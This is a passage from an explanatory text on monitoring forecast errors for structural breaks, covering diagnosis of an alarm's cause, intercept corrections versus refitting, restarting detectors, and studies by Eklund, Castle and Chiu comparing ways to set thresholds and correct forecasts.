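Chen and colleagues also applied the method to weekly deaths in the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., after removing the seasonal pattern. It raised an alarm in the week ending 28 March 2020, and its interval for the time of the change began in the week ending 21 March. The affected states were New York, New Jersey, Connecticut, Michigan and Louisiana. These dates and states match the start of the first wave of Covid-19 deaths. A run that began with the training data also found a smaller change in the winter of 2017–18, during a bad influenza season, so the training period had contained a change.

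### Finding the cause

The signed and squared errors since the estimated date separate the main causes.

| Errors since the estimated date | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New average, same spread around it | Bias | Correct the intercept |
| Same average, larger squares | Wider spread | Widen the intervals |
| Most of the evidence comes from one error | Outlier or data fault | Check the record and leave the model alone |
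| Errors keep growing in one direction | Change in trend | Correct the trend or refit |

If 20 standardised errors since the change average 0.9 and their squares average 1.85, their variance is $1.85-0.9^2=1.04$. This is close to the baseline value of 1, so the problem is bias. If the errors averaged 0.1 and their squares 2.3, the variance would be 2.29 and the problem would be increased spread.

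To check for an outlier, the forecaster can remove the largest error and recalculate the statistic. If an error exactly cancels the forecast, the system recorded zero parcels, which points to a data fault. If the cause is still unclear, the next error often helps, because it has only a 0.5% chance of falling outside the 1% limits on the same side as the previous one when nothing has changed.

The baseline may also cause the alarm, which is one reason to treat a rejected test as the first step of a triage, as Chiu and colleagues do. In their results for the Bank of England's forecasts, errors in estimates of current-quarter GDP growth averaged 0.15 percentage points in 2012–16. The test flagged a deterioration against a baseline of 2000–11, when errors averaged −0.04. When the baseline left out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009, its average rose to 0.23 and the test flagged an improvement.

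### Correcting the forecasts

An intercept correction adds the average recent error to each new forecast. Refitting the model on data since the change can also correct its other coefficients, but there may be too few observations to estimate them well. Refitting on the whole record uses many more observations, most of them from before the change.

Suppose that an office fitted a model with 14 coefficients to 365 days of data, and volumes then rose by half a standard deviation. With an error variance of 1, estimating $k$ coefficients from $m$ observations adds about $k/m$ to the mean squared error. After $m$ days at the new level, the three responses add approximately

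$$\underbrace{0.25\left(\tfrac{365}{365+m}\right)^2+\tfrac{14}{365+m}}_{\text{refit on all data}},\qquad \underbrace{\tfrac{14}{m}}_{\text{refit on new data}},\qquad \underbrace{\tfrac{13}{365}+\tfrac1m}_{\text{correct the intercept}}.$$

| Days since the change | Refit on all data | Refit on new data | Correct the intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 67 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
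| 100 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 365 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Leaving the model alone adds 0.29 to the error. At a threshold of 17, the alarm comes after about 68 days. At that point the two kinds of refit are equally good, and the intercept correction adds a quarter as much error as either. The correction works well here because only the level changed. If the other coefficients had also changed enough to add 0.1 to the error after the correction, refitting on new data would become the better choice after about 96 days. A sensible sequence is to correct the intercept at once and refit later.

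The forecaster can also combine the old and new models. If $d$ is the shift and $k$ the number of coefficients to estimate again, the best weight on the new estimate is about

$$w=\frac{md^2}{md^2+k}.$$

Here $md^2$ measures the evidence for the change and is about 17 at the alarm. The new estimate should then get 94% of the weight if only the intercept changed, and 55% if the model has 14 coefficients to re-estimate.

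When the spread has changed, the forecaster rescales the intervals. If the standard deviation rises from 200 to 300 parcels, a 95% interval widens from ±392 to ±588. An estimate of the new standard deviation from 20 errors is typically off by about 16%, so rounding it up is safer.

Waiting is best when the alarm rests on one or two errors or the change is likely to be short. It is also best when the model adapts by itself, because adding an intercept correction would correct the same bias twice.

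### Restarting the detector

The new baseline should start at the estimated changepoint rather than at the alarm, so that it includes the errors in between. Leaving out the first $11/d^2$ of these errors, where $d$ is the size of the shift in standard deviations, helps keep errors from before the shift out of the baseline if the estimated date is too early. After a shift of one standard deviation and an alarm 17 days later, this leaves about six errors from after the shift.

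The restarted detector does not yet have enough history to detect a moderate shift. The table shows how many clean errors it needs first, ignoring noise and using a threshold of 17.

| Next shift, in standard deviations | Errors needed to detect it at all | Errors needed to keep the delay within twice the usual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68 | 136 |
| 1 | 17 | 34 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |

If the detector restarts with six clean errors, it needs another 11 days before it can detect a shift of one standard deviation, and two months before it can detect a shift half that size.

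A temporary change, such as a Christmas peak, needs a second detector that tests for a return to the old level. It can use Page's recursion, because the forecaster knows roughly how large the return shift will be. If the errors moved by one standard deviation 30 days ago and now move back, this detector takes about 17 days to raise an alarm, compared with about 39 for the restarted FOCuS detector.

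Intercept corrections can also hide the next change. Castle and colleagues suggest that a forecasting agency could publish the corrected forecasts and keep a record of the uncorrected ones. The errors of the uncorrected forecasts are better to monitor.

### Does monitoring improve forecasts?

A forecaster can also give old data less weight all the time, without waiting for an alarm. *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) compares the two approaches. Its monitoring method fits the model to all the data until a CUSUM test raises an alarm, then waits a few periods and gradually transfers weight to a model fitted only to data since the alarm. The paper compares this method with a rolling window, exponentially declining weights, and an average of the forecasts from every possible window.

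The first simulations used an autoregressive model whose intercept changed after observation 110, with forecasts up to observation 150. The table shows the root mean squared error relative to a model fitted to the whole record, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Method | No change | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 0.8 | Shift of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, 20-period transfer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
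| Rolling window of 20 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Exponential weights, slow decay | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Exponential weights, fast decay | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

Monitoring did no harm when nothing changed, but it helped little after a shift, partly because of the method's design. The method treats the alarm as the date of the change, so it discards the observations made between the change and the alarm. The new model also starts with almost no weight, although the formula above would give a two-coefficient model about 89% of the weight at a threshold of 17. If the alarm comes 15 periods after the change, the new model takes over completely only near the end of the simulation. A method that estimated when the change happened and transferred weight faster would probably do better.

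Eklund and colleagues then forecast 94 UK and 97 US quarterly economic series. Full-sample tests found breaks in 33 of the UK series but only six of the US ones. The table gives the average relative error.

| Method | UK 1992–99 | UK 2000–08 | US 1975–86 | US 1986–97 | US 1998–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.978 | 0.972 | 1.011 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Average over all windows | 0.918 | 0.903 | 1.032 | 0.987 | 0.952 |
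| Exponential weights, slow decay | 0.925 | 0.914 | 1.043 | 0.987 | 0.984 |

Eklund and colleagues found that averaging over windows was the best choice overall and that monitoring was hard to recommend. They see avoiding large losses as monitoring's advantage. In the UK data, monitoring was never more than 5% worse than the full-sample model, while averaging was up to 30% worse. In the US data, however, monitoring made the error for one series 62% larger in 1998–2008.

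This comparison covers only point forecasts. An organisation can use averaging for its forecasts and still monitor their errors, because giving old data less weight does not reveal a data fault or explain a change.

### Rapid correction of UK inflation forecasts

Castle and colleagues report much larger gains from reacting to forecast errors. They model the logarithm of UK consumer prices as a trend that can change direction. After the first large error they add an indicator variable for that month alone, which treats the error as an outlier and leaves the trend unchanged. If the next error is also large and has the same sign, they test whether a new trend can replace the indicators.

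They applied this month by month from 2021. Pairs of large errors in April and May 2021, October and November 2021, and April and May 2022 each led to a new trend. Forecasts from the third new trend for the next 16 months had a root mean squared error of 0.47% and followed annual inflation past its peak and most of the way down. A single error in October 2023 led to the last new trend. Its forecasts for April to August 2024, tested on data published after they built the model, had an error of 0.43%. In three years the method made only seven large one-month errors.

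Most of these forecasts were made after the event. Castle and colleagues also chose August 2021 as the start of the second new trend by looking at a plot of the errors, so a forecaster at the time might have chosen a different date. In their simulations, adding a new trend when nothing had changed made forecasts worse, most of all when the trend was based on one observation.

The two studies disagree partly because they use different benchmarks. A fixed trend doesn't adapt after a break, so its errors grow every month and correcting it improves the forecasts a lot. Eklund and colleagues' autoregressive benchmark uses the latest value, so it partly adjusts by itself and correction helps less.

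### Letting the cost of a missed break set the error rate

Both studies use conventional significance levels. Chiu and colleagues propose weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed breaks, which can justify much higher levels. Suppose that a test statistic has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0 without a break and $\mu$ after one. If a false alarm and a missed break are equally harmful, the best cutoff is $\mu/2$. For $\mu=1$, this gives a 31% probability of a false alarm and a 31% probability of missing the break, whereas a 5% test would miss it 74% of the time. For $\mu=3$, the best false alarm probability is only 7%.

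For the Bank of England's forecasts of 13 economic series, Chiu and colleagues found that the best significance levels were between 28% and 50%, because there were only 20 quarters of errors after the supposed break. At 50%, the test is little better than a coin toss. The best levels fell mostly to between 5% and 30% when they tested whether a break in one series, such as wages, mattered for the forecast of GDP or inflation, because such breaks were easier to detect.

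High significance levels make sense only if a false alarm does little harm. With 13 series and four forecast horizons, tests at the 40% level would flag about 21 changes when nothing had changed. Chiu and colleagues treat false alarms and missed changes as equally harmful to make the method easier to explain, but an organisation should weigh the two by their consequences for its own work.

The same reasoning can set the threshold $c$ for a detector that runs every day. Suppose that a real change comes once a year and that a false alarm costs as much as $F$ days of undetected bias. A threshold of 17 gives one false alarm in ten years, and the rate falls in proportion to $e^{-c/2}$. The total cost of false alarms and delays is then lowest at

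$$c=17+2\log\frac{Fd^2}{20}.$$

For a shift of one standard deviation, the ten-year setting is therefore right if a false alarm is as bad as 20 days of bias. If a false alarm is only as bad as one day of bias, because an analyst just has to look at a chart, the best threshold is 11, which gives a false alarm about every six months.
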